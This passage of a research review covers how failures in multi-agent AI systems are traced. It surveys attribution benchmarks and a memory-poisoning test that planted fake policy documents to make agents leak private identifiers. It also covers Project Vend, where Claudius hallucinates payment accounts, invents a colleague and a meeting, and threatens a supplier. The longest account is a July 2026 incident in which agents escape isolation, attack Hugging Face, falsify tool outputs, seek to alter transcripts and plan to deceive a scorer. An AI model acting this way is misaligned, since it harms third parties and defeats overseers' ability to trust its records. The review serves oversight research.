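The writer states the false figure in the report, but the search agent introduced it, so the definition places the failure at step 2. Hirsch and colleagues' procedure would stop at the writer, because their audit counts citing the notes instead of the filing as an error. A team using the definition would therefore improve how the search agent reads tables, while a team using the audit would make the writer open its sources.

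The definition leaves room for judgement at steps 3 and 4. If the analyst reread the filing and corrected only its own forecast, the note would still contain 14% and the writer would probably copy it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues allow later actions to change "to ensure correctness". Read generously, this means the writer would then use 4% too, which makes step 3 decisive. Step 4 counts only if the writer made a mistake, which depends on whether its job included checking the notes.

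Many failures have no well-defined single responsible step, according to studies cited in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). *DeFA* (2026), which proposes a method for finding the responsible step, reports that Who&When Pro, a later collection of runs, accepts several answers for some of them.

### How people label failed runs

Who&When contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems. An algorithm built 126 of the systems, each for a single question. The other is Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of five agents designed by hand. Three experts divided the logs among themselves and marked which agent caused each failure, at which step, and why. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, discussed those until everyone agreed, and then reviewed one another's work. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to choose the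 one whose mistake decided the outcome. The labels are therefore informed opinions about what would have happened if that mistake had been corrected, which could be tested by rerunning the system with the correction.

In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked every error in a trace instead of one decisive step. The 148 traces contain 841 errors, almost six per trace. Most of the traces come from a team of agents that searches the web, and the rest from a single agent that fixes software. The researchers gave the software agent constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the errors. Hallucinations are divided into false statements and invented tool results. A separate category covers misinterpreting a tool's output, as the search agent did with the filing.

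To measure agreement, reviewers went through 63 traces again and changed 5% to 6% of the spans. This is weaker evidence of high agreement than Deshpande and colleagues suggest, because about 71% of all spans in the collection contain no error, and many of those are easy to leave unchanged. If reviewers changed only spans with errors, they would have changed roughly one in five of them. Labels for false statements were among the most frequently revised, at 21% to 23% of the changes. The annotators did not check information outside the trace, so they could catch an agent misreading a page but not false information on a page the agent had read correctly.

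The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, classifies what kind of failure occurred. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises its 14 failure types under three headings:

- **System design:** agents violate their task or role, or lack a rule for when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** agents restart the conversation, drift from the task or ignore one another's input.
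- **Task verification:** agents check results insufficiently or incorrectly.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares as 42%, 37% and 21%, based on more than 200 traces, but *Maat* (2026) warns that the percentages differ between revisions of MAST. The public collection has since grown to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, according to *ToMAS* (2026). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a language model labelled these traces, so any frequencies calculated from them include that model's mistakes.

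The frequencies also depend on the system. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents, repeating earlier steps accounted for 15.7%, incorrect verification for 9.1% and withholding information for 0.8%. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues developed MAST from teams with a common coordinator and workspace. Some of its failure types, such as lost conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

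Knowing the type of failure is not enough to find where a false claim began. The running example would probably count as missing verification, since neither the analyst nor the writer opened the filing. That label is a reason to add a check, but it does not identify the misread table as the source of the error.

### How often models find the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to read a log. In the first, the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step at fault. In the second, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake and keeps halving that part until one step is left. In the third, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees. The table gives GPT-4o's results, averaged over the two kinds of system and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question. The last column covers only Magentic-One's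 logs.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | none |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |

Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent but worse than random guessing for finding the step. Even the step-by-step method did worse than chance on the automatically built teams when it wasn't given the correct answer, finding 15.3% of the steps compared with 19.1% for random guesses. This case is important because people investigating a failure in real use often have no correct answer to consult.

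On Magentic-One, a combined method raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3% but used 149,177 tokens. The model first read the whole log to choose an agent, then went through only that agent's steps. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and no method found more than a few of the responsible steps in logs with 93 to 130 steps.

Newer models do better with the same simple method. *ReCast* (2026) tested step-by-step reading with three models and reports the accuracy for each kind of system:

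| Kind of system | Random guess | GPT-4o, 2025 | Three models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by an algorithm | 19% | 15% to 26% | 30% to 32% |
| Magentic-One | 4% | 7% to 9% | 17% to 21% |

Part of the improvement may come from different test conditions. For GPT-4o, access to the correct answer alone made a ten-point difference on the automatically built teams. *DeFA* also tested the step-by-step method in 2026. The method found the right step in 22% to 27% of all 184 logs and the right agent in 41% to 47%. Both papers use these results as baselines for their own methods, so the results reflect plain prompting rather than the best achievable accuracy.

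Naming the agent responsible for a failure is easier than naming the step, because one agent may take many steps. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a model can choose the wrong step and still get credit for naming the right agent if that agent also took the chosen step.

Allowing a margin of error raises the scores and can make a method look more accurate than it is. In *DeFA*'s tests, about 60% of answers were within three steps of the labelled one. However, two thirds of the logs come from the automatically built teams and have at most ten steps, and two steps picked at random from ten are within three of each other 58% of the time. Scores can also mislead if most responsible steps come early, because a program that always names an early step will score well without reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent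 Failure Detection and Attribution* therefore reports only the gain over a baseline that uses position alone.

The same paper cites findings that many test collections supply only partial traces, and that access to the full run can change how well a method performs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces TraceElephant, one of the newer collections. In *ReCast*'s tests, step-by-step reading found between 11% and 29% of the steps responsible for failures in TraceElephant, depending on the model and the part of the collection.

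TRAIL is harder in another way, because a model has to find every error and put it in the right category. The best model in May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, located 55% of the errors in the web-search traces. Its joint accuracy, which requires both the right location and the right category, was 18% on those traces and 5% on the software traces, or 11% overall. On a scale where 1 means finding every case with no false alarms, Gemini scored 0.67 for detecting misinterpreted tool outputs, but nearly all the models scored 0 for detecting failures to keep track of earlier context. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are probably too low for today's systems.

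Verdicts that are unreliable for single runs can still be useful in aggregate. Across Magentic-One's failures, all three of Zhang, Yin and colleagues' methods identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible, as did the experts. An engineer could use this to decide which agent to improve first.

### Judging one decision at a time

Finding the step that caused a failure is hard partly because each step depends on those before it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, avoided this problem by testing single decisions. They searched existing tests of agents for situations that often lead to hallucinations, such as a web page that fails to change after a click. For each test case, they stopped the run just before the risky decision and saved everything the agent could see. They then gave this snapshot to a model and asked for the next action. This method lets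 researchers test different models on the same decision, and repeat the test, without rerunning the task.

A second model judges the action, using instructions written for that type of situation. An action counts as a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run, or what the agent currently observes. In one case, an agent has to send new passwords to two colleagues. Its click to open the second colleague's chat fails, so the screen still shows the first colleague's. If the agent assumes the click worked, it sends the second colleague's password to the first.

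Under this definition, an agent hallucinates when it clicks a button that does not exist, but makes an ordinary mistake when it chooses the wrong button because it does not know the software. The judge therefore has to infer why the agent acted as it did, and the judge's errors directly affect the results. Because the judge's instructions differ between types of situation, a comparison with human verdicts has to cover each type.

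In the running example, a tester could freeze the run after the search agent has opened the filing, ask for the note 100 times and count how often it contains 14%. The count would show how often the agent misreads the filing, which a single log cannot show. The same test would find no error by the analyst, whose forecast is faithful to the note. A snapshot also covers only one action, so it does not show whether a later agent would have caught the mistake.

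### Errors that do not change the course of a run

An engineer without time to read a trace might instead look for unusual behaviour, such as extra steps or failed tools. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) tested how well such signs reveal bad input. They ran 32 tasks that had attached files with both clean and corrupted input, producing 614 pairs of runs across three models.

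The researchers changed what the software had extracted from the files rather than the files themselves, because extraction errors are more common than damaged files. In tables, for example, they swapped columns or changed a unit without changing its label. In documents, they altered numbers, removed passages or imitated scanning errors. They also blurred images and added noise to recordings. They kept the agents, prompts, tools and random seeds the same.

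To compare two runs, the software reduced each logged event to its outline, such as which agent acted next, which tool it used and whether the tool succeeded. It left out the content. The distance between a clean run τ and a corrupted run τ′ is

d = (number of edits that turn one list of events into the other) / (length of the longer list)

A distance of 0 means that two runs had the same sequence of events. If a run with three events grew to nine, the distance would be at least 6/9, or 0.67. On a subset of 20 tasks, repeated clean runs had a median distance of 0, so most of the larger differences probably came from the corrupted input.

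| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearly the same events** | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| **Different events** | 40.3% | 39.9% |

A check of final answers would miss the 40.3% of runs that took a detour and returned to the original answer. Mazhar and colleagues call these runs "recovered", though the original answer was not necessarily right. The agents detected something odd and tried other tools or repeated their work, using a median of 1.5 times as many tokens. If the original answer was right, the check would miss the extra token use and a weakness in the system, but not a wrong result.

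The 15.3% are more dangerous for a team that monitors only behaviour, because their answers changed while their events and token use stayed almost the same. The running example falls into this group. If the extraction software turned 4% into 14%, the search agent would still save a note, the analyst would still make a forecast and the writer would still write a report, so the distance from a clean run would be 0.

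In this experiment, a difference in events would be a misleading alarm for changed answers, because it would flag 72% of the runs whose answer changed and 90% of those whose answer stayed the same. It also requires a clean run for comparison, which a team in normal operation does not have. Many existing safeguards check for failed tools, repeated attempts and high costs, and they would miss the same silent errors.

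The first event that differs helps somewhat with diagnosis. A difference near the start usually means that the agents could not read the input properly, while a later one suggests that the input looked normal until an agent calculated with it. However, the error may have entered much earlier than the event where it became visible. Mazhar and colleagues propose following the recorded dependencies back from that event and rerunning the task without each suspect input, but leave this to later work. They acknowledge that the exact percentages depend on their team of agents. The share of detours with an unchanged answer ranged from 35% to 49% across the three models.

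### When a false memory looks like a faulty model

If the error comes from an earlier session, the trace of the failed run may contain no mistake by any agent. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes 64 such cases constructed for a security test. In each, a document planted in shared memory looked like an official policy and led the agents to include private identifiers in reports.

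Their abstract reports that "the attribution system confidently blamed the model" in all 64. This is true of only one of the three methods they adapted from Who&When:

| Method | Verdict on the 64 cases |
|---|---|
| Whole log at once | memory in 32, the model in 32 |
| Repeated halving | the model in 64 |
| Step by step | "ambiguous" in 64 |

None of the methods was reliable, but they failed in different ways. The paper's very small p-value should also be interpreted cautiously, because it comes from comparing the second method with the 53.5% accuracy that Zhang, Yin and colleagues reported for naming the responsible agent. Choosing between the memory and the model is a different task, so 53.5% is not a meaningful baseline for it.

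A company that mistakenly blames the model may retrain it and leave the document in memory, where the agents will retrieve it again. When the document was added, the store did not record who had supplied it and treated it like every other document. Ahad and colleagues argue that an audit of the model's behaviour alone cannot distinguish this situation from a badly behaved model with a clean memory. A trace that includes the agent's written reasoning can help. For 59 of 65 planted documents, the reasoning cited the document as its authority, so a person who read the reasoning could find the document but not learn whether it was genuine.

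Rerunning the task worked much better than reading the logs. The researchers removed one memory entry at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and reran the task until the harm disappeared. This identified the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones, though with so few harmless cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be close to 20%. In the three cases it missed, removing the planted document did not stop the harm, apparently because the model picked up the pattern from other medical text and earlier outputs in memory.

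### What it costs to keep and read the logs

For Who&When, three experts spent 84 hours on 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log. For TRAIL, the first reading took 30 to 40 minutes per trace. Four rounds of checking raised the total to 110–120 minutes per trace, or roughly 275 hours for the whole collection. A team that runs thousands of tasks a day could review only a small sample this way.

Models read faster than people, but the traces can be too long for them. TRAIL's web-search traces average about 287,000 tokens with GPT-4.1's tokenizer, its software traces average about 617,000, and the longest trace has 7.5 million. Three of the eight models tested could not process the software traces at all. Accuracy also tended to fall on every measure as traces grew longer.

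Storage is probably the smaller expense. At about four bytes per token, an average web-search trace takes up a little over one megabyte, so a million would need about 1.1 terabytes before compression. Images, recordings and copies of web pages would add to this.

Protecting privacy adds further work. Deshpande and colleagues checked every trace by hand for personal data before giving it to the annotators. A company's traces may also contain customer records or, as in the *MIRAGE-Bench* example, passwords. Keeping only the sequence of events would protect this information but hide errors such as the misread growth figure.

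## Observations and incident reports from deployed systems

Researchers who study failed runs already know that the runs failed, but in a deployed system somebody has to notice an error before anyone can look for it in the logs. Companies and outside investigators have published a few accounts of errors found this way.

### A research product without published error rates

Besides the citation agent and traces, Anthropic used a model judge, human testers and user complaints to find errors in its multi-agent research system. The judge scores each report from 0 to 1 on five criteria, including whether the claims match the sources and whether the cited sources match the claims. Anthropic tried several judges and found that a single call with a single prompt gave the most consistent scores and the closest match to human judgement.

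Human testers noticed that early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent research system preferred pages written to rank high in search results over more authoritative sources, such as academic PDFs. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped. Anthropic gives this as an example of what automated tests miss.

Anthropic's published figures cover performance and speed. On an internal test, a team of agents did 90.2% better than a single agent, and parallel work cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. Anthropic gives no figure for how often a finished report contains a false claim or a citation that doesn't support its sentence. It writes that the citation step "ensures all claims are properly attributed to their sources", but does not describe what the citation agent does when it finds no support. It also gives no measurements for its statements that the judge agrees well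 with people and that such systems can operate reliably at scale. Audits of other research agents found many unsupported citations, so the attribution claim especially needs measurement.

Early in development, Anthropic tested changes on about 20 queries. That sample is large enough to detect the kind of effect Anthropic had in mind, a rise in the success rate from 30% to 80%, but too small to detect rare errors. If 5% of reports contained a serious false claim, there would be a 36% chance that none of the 20 test reports did.

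The design also leaves little room for cross-checking during the research. Helpers cannot coordinate with one another, and the lead agent cannot redirect them until they finish. If a helper misreads a page, the lead agent is the first that could notice, and by then it is working from the helper's findings.

### False entries in a shopkeeper's notes

In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs, an agent named Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose and priced the stock and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic staff, over Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model's context window. No second agent reviewed its work in this phase.

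For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had hallucinated. Anthropic does not report how the error was discovered or how many customers it affected.

On 31 March, Claudius described discussing restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie, and staff objected that a language model cannot do that.

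Claudius's notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned there that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to normal work.

After staff objected, the agent returned to normal behaviour, but its memory now contained a new false entry about a meeting. Anyone who watched only the shop would have concluded that the problem was over. To find the entry, someone had to read the agent's notes and know that the meeting had never happened.

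Even a correct objection did not always have a lasting effect. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when about 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

### A supervisor with the same blind spots

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models and added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, that acted as chief executive. The two agents talked in their own Slack channel, and Cash had to approve financial decisions. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Cash denied over 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Nobody labelled which requests deserved approval, so these figures don't give a false-alarm rate or a catch rate.

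Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash, the shop's chief executive agent, arrived, and the number of items given away halved. However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the entire revenue from a sale. Anthropic suggests that the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash. It attributes the weak supervision partly to both agents running on the same underlying model and sharing many of the same deficiencies.

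Several false claims got past both agents or came from the supervisor itself:

- **A legal error.** An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts.
- **An unsupported vote.** During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed that a whole part of the organisation had voted for one option. Claudius accepted this without evidence, and later announced that a member of staff had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to reverse the decision.
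- **A wrong sum.** One of Cash's messages gives a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap should be $12,350.80. Anthropic reprints the message without mentioning the mistake.
- **An inflated success.** In a conversation that lasted most of a night, Cash claimed an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius repeated the claim in a summary and praised it. Staff sometimes found such conversations when they woke up.

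Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later tested the agents in their own newsroom. They gave Claudius an official-looking, apparently AI-generated document in which the company's board suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash, who accepted the news after the two discussed it, and everything in the shop became free. Both agents were examining the same forged document, so their discussion added no evidence about what the board had decided.

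A required lookup worked better than review by a second agent. When a customer asked for a new product, the new prompts told Claudius to check the price and delivery time before answering. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes. Quoted prices rose and delivery times lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic reports no error rates from before or after the change, and Claudius also got better tools during the same phase, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, the lookup gave Claudius information from outside the conversation, which a second agent running on the same model could not supply by rereading Claudius's messages.

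### Reconstructing the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The board became an unplanned shared memory with no reliable record of who had written what.

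METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what happened on the board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They worked with a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. OpenAI supplied the data and had the right to redact the report.

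To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the board, excluding files, and searched for the action that wrote each one. They found it for 93 messages. For six more, they could identify only the agent, often because a transcript ended early or the agent's workspace had reverted to an earlier state and lost recent activity. METR concludes that the transcripts cover slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. Given the sample size, the true share of traceable messages could plausibly be between 86% and 97%.

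This sample could not include messages that agents sent elsewhere. The investigators found several other channels, including shared files on outside services, but their scans suggest that these carried a small minority of the messages.

On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack, and they could trace only 3 of 15 sampled messages about it. From the later, much more complete set of logs, they learned that agents had falsified some of the records and that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a phase of a project, was part of an agent's name.

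The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so the investigators estimated the times from tool outputs that showed the current time. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The sequence of events is therefore least certain where tool outputs rarely showed the time.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had falsified. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared with the output "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests, but their search missed some cases, and skilful changes might leave no visible sign. Signed tool receipts might not solve this, because they are reliable only if the agent cannot tamper with the software that runs its tools. An agent that replaced an output before the software signed it would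 get a valid receipt for a false output.

Access to the logs also changed the account of why the agents acted. The Decoder, an AI news site, had reported that, according to OpenAI's first report, the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR found that they seemed mainly interested in how the test would be scored. Among 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. A model assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to inspect them closely. The two aims also overlap, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

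### Mistakes by the agents that read the logs

The investigators could not read a thousand long transcripts themselves, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and produced well over a thousand pages. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects other errors remain, and thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of those it found.

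The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and its review moved further from their own reading. It suggested that the first analysis agent might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the board had approved the action.

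Some counts from the logs depend heavily on how the behavior is defined. A narrow search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in altering their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the share at around 50%. Another search, for agents that had considered alerting a person to the misconduct, returned ten results, of which only three to six were real. People can check ten results by hand, but that does not show how many cases the search missed.

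### Claims that agents tested and claims they repeated

METR did not measure how often agents on the board checked one another. Its case histories include both successful checks and false claims that spread:

| Claim on the board | What other agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A formula gives the expected answers to the test | one agent compared its result with a real answer | confirmed |
| Workspaces reset because they run out of memory | agents reported resets without heavy memory use | the idea lost support |
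| Resets come at regular intervals | agents compared a prediction with what happened | the prediction failed |
| Hugging Face's network might lead to the test's target programs | agents searched for a connection | they found none |
| The scorer will read each agent's transcript | agents planned around it | the false belief persisted |

The last claim had the largest effect. The agents had read a research paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not included this check. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the board went into ways to satisfy or deceive the check the agents expected.

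Agents could check the other claims during their runs, but scoring began only after an agent submitted its work, which normally ended the run, so agents had little chance to see the result and report it. They also avoided submitting answers they thought the scorer would reject, so their mistaken belief kept them from the evidence that could have corrected it. Some agents eventually set up scripts to send back information after submission, but these had not corrected the belief by 13 July.

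The claim also passed from one agent to the next as established knowledge. The agent that started the board sent a newcomer a file of findings and described the scorer as strict about how an answer was obtained. In its reasoning, the newcomer decided it didn't need to check a piece of source code because its predecessor had confirmed that someone had already inspected it. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of other agents.

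A failed prediction did not always end speculation either. After other agents had refuted the first claim about regular resets, another inferred a new interval from two waves of resets. It warned others of a third wave and persuaded them to hurry their plans, but the wave did not arrive when predicted.

Agents could post under any name. On 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Several agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the non-file messages the investigators could classify for the whole period. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature. Even a verified signature would not have exposed the false belief about the scorer.

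Agents also treated silence as approval. One announced a risky step and said it would go ahead unless another agent objected, but it allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply and proceeded when nobody answered. With so little time, the lack of objections was not evidence that anyone had examined the plan.

### Published advice and the cases

For agents that change stored information over many steps, Anthropic advises developers to judge whether the final state is correct, with checkpoints for complex tasks, so that an agent isn't penalised for taking an unexpected but valid route. The April episode in Project Vend shows why the final state has to include the agent's memory. If a tester had looked only at how Claudius served customers, the agent would have passed while its notes still contained an invented meeting.

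Anthropic also recommends using a model judge together with human testing. The cases support human testing, since people noticed the onion contract, the invented colleague and the poor choice of sources. The cases do not show how many errors the judge would have caught, because Anthropic has not published a comparison of the judge and human testers on the same outputs.

After the July incident, METR called for companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would prefer independent researchers to conduct these investigations, or at least review them. The investigators' experience at OpenAI suggests that outside reviewers also need to be able to measure how complete the record is, because the first sets of transcripts left out most of the activity related to the attack.

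### Why incident reports give no catch rate

To calculate a catch rate, a team has to know how many false claims its check caught and how many it missed. An incident report can include the number caught and sometimes a few misses discovered later, but not the misses that nobody noticed. Suppose a company reports that its checks caught 40 false claims. The catch rate is 80% if they missed 10 others and 10% if they missed 360, and the report could be the same in both cases.

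Calculating a false-alarm rate requires the number of true claims and the number of those wrongly flagged. The number of true claims cannot be taken from the count of 70,000 messages and files in the July incident, because one message can contain several claims, a question or part of a plan. Also, no one labeled all the claims in the collection as true or false.

The errors that people notice are also unlikely to be typical. An agent that promises to deliver snacks while wearing a blazer attracts attention. The $63.55 mistake in Cash's message is much easier to overlook, as is a growth figure of 14% that should be 4%. A company that starts keeping better logs will probably report more incidents even if its agents make no more mistakes.

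A team could estimate a catch rate by randomly sampling claims from its logs, including those that raised no alarm, and having people compare each one with its source. If 50 of 500 sampled claims were false and the system had flagged 30 of those, the estimate would be 60%, with a plausible range from about 46% to 72%. The other 450 claims would give the false-alarm rate.

Another method estimates how many false claims were missed by having two reviewers search the same records separately. Suppose one finds 30 false claims, the other finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. If the reviewers work independently and all false claims are equally easy to find, the second reviewer, who found two thirds of the first one's list, probably found two thirds of all the false claims, which implies a total of 60. Together they found 50, so about 10 remain. But if both reviewers are language models that miss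 the same false claims, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.
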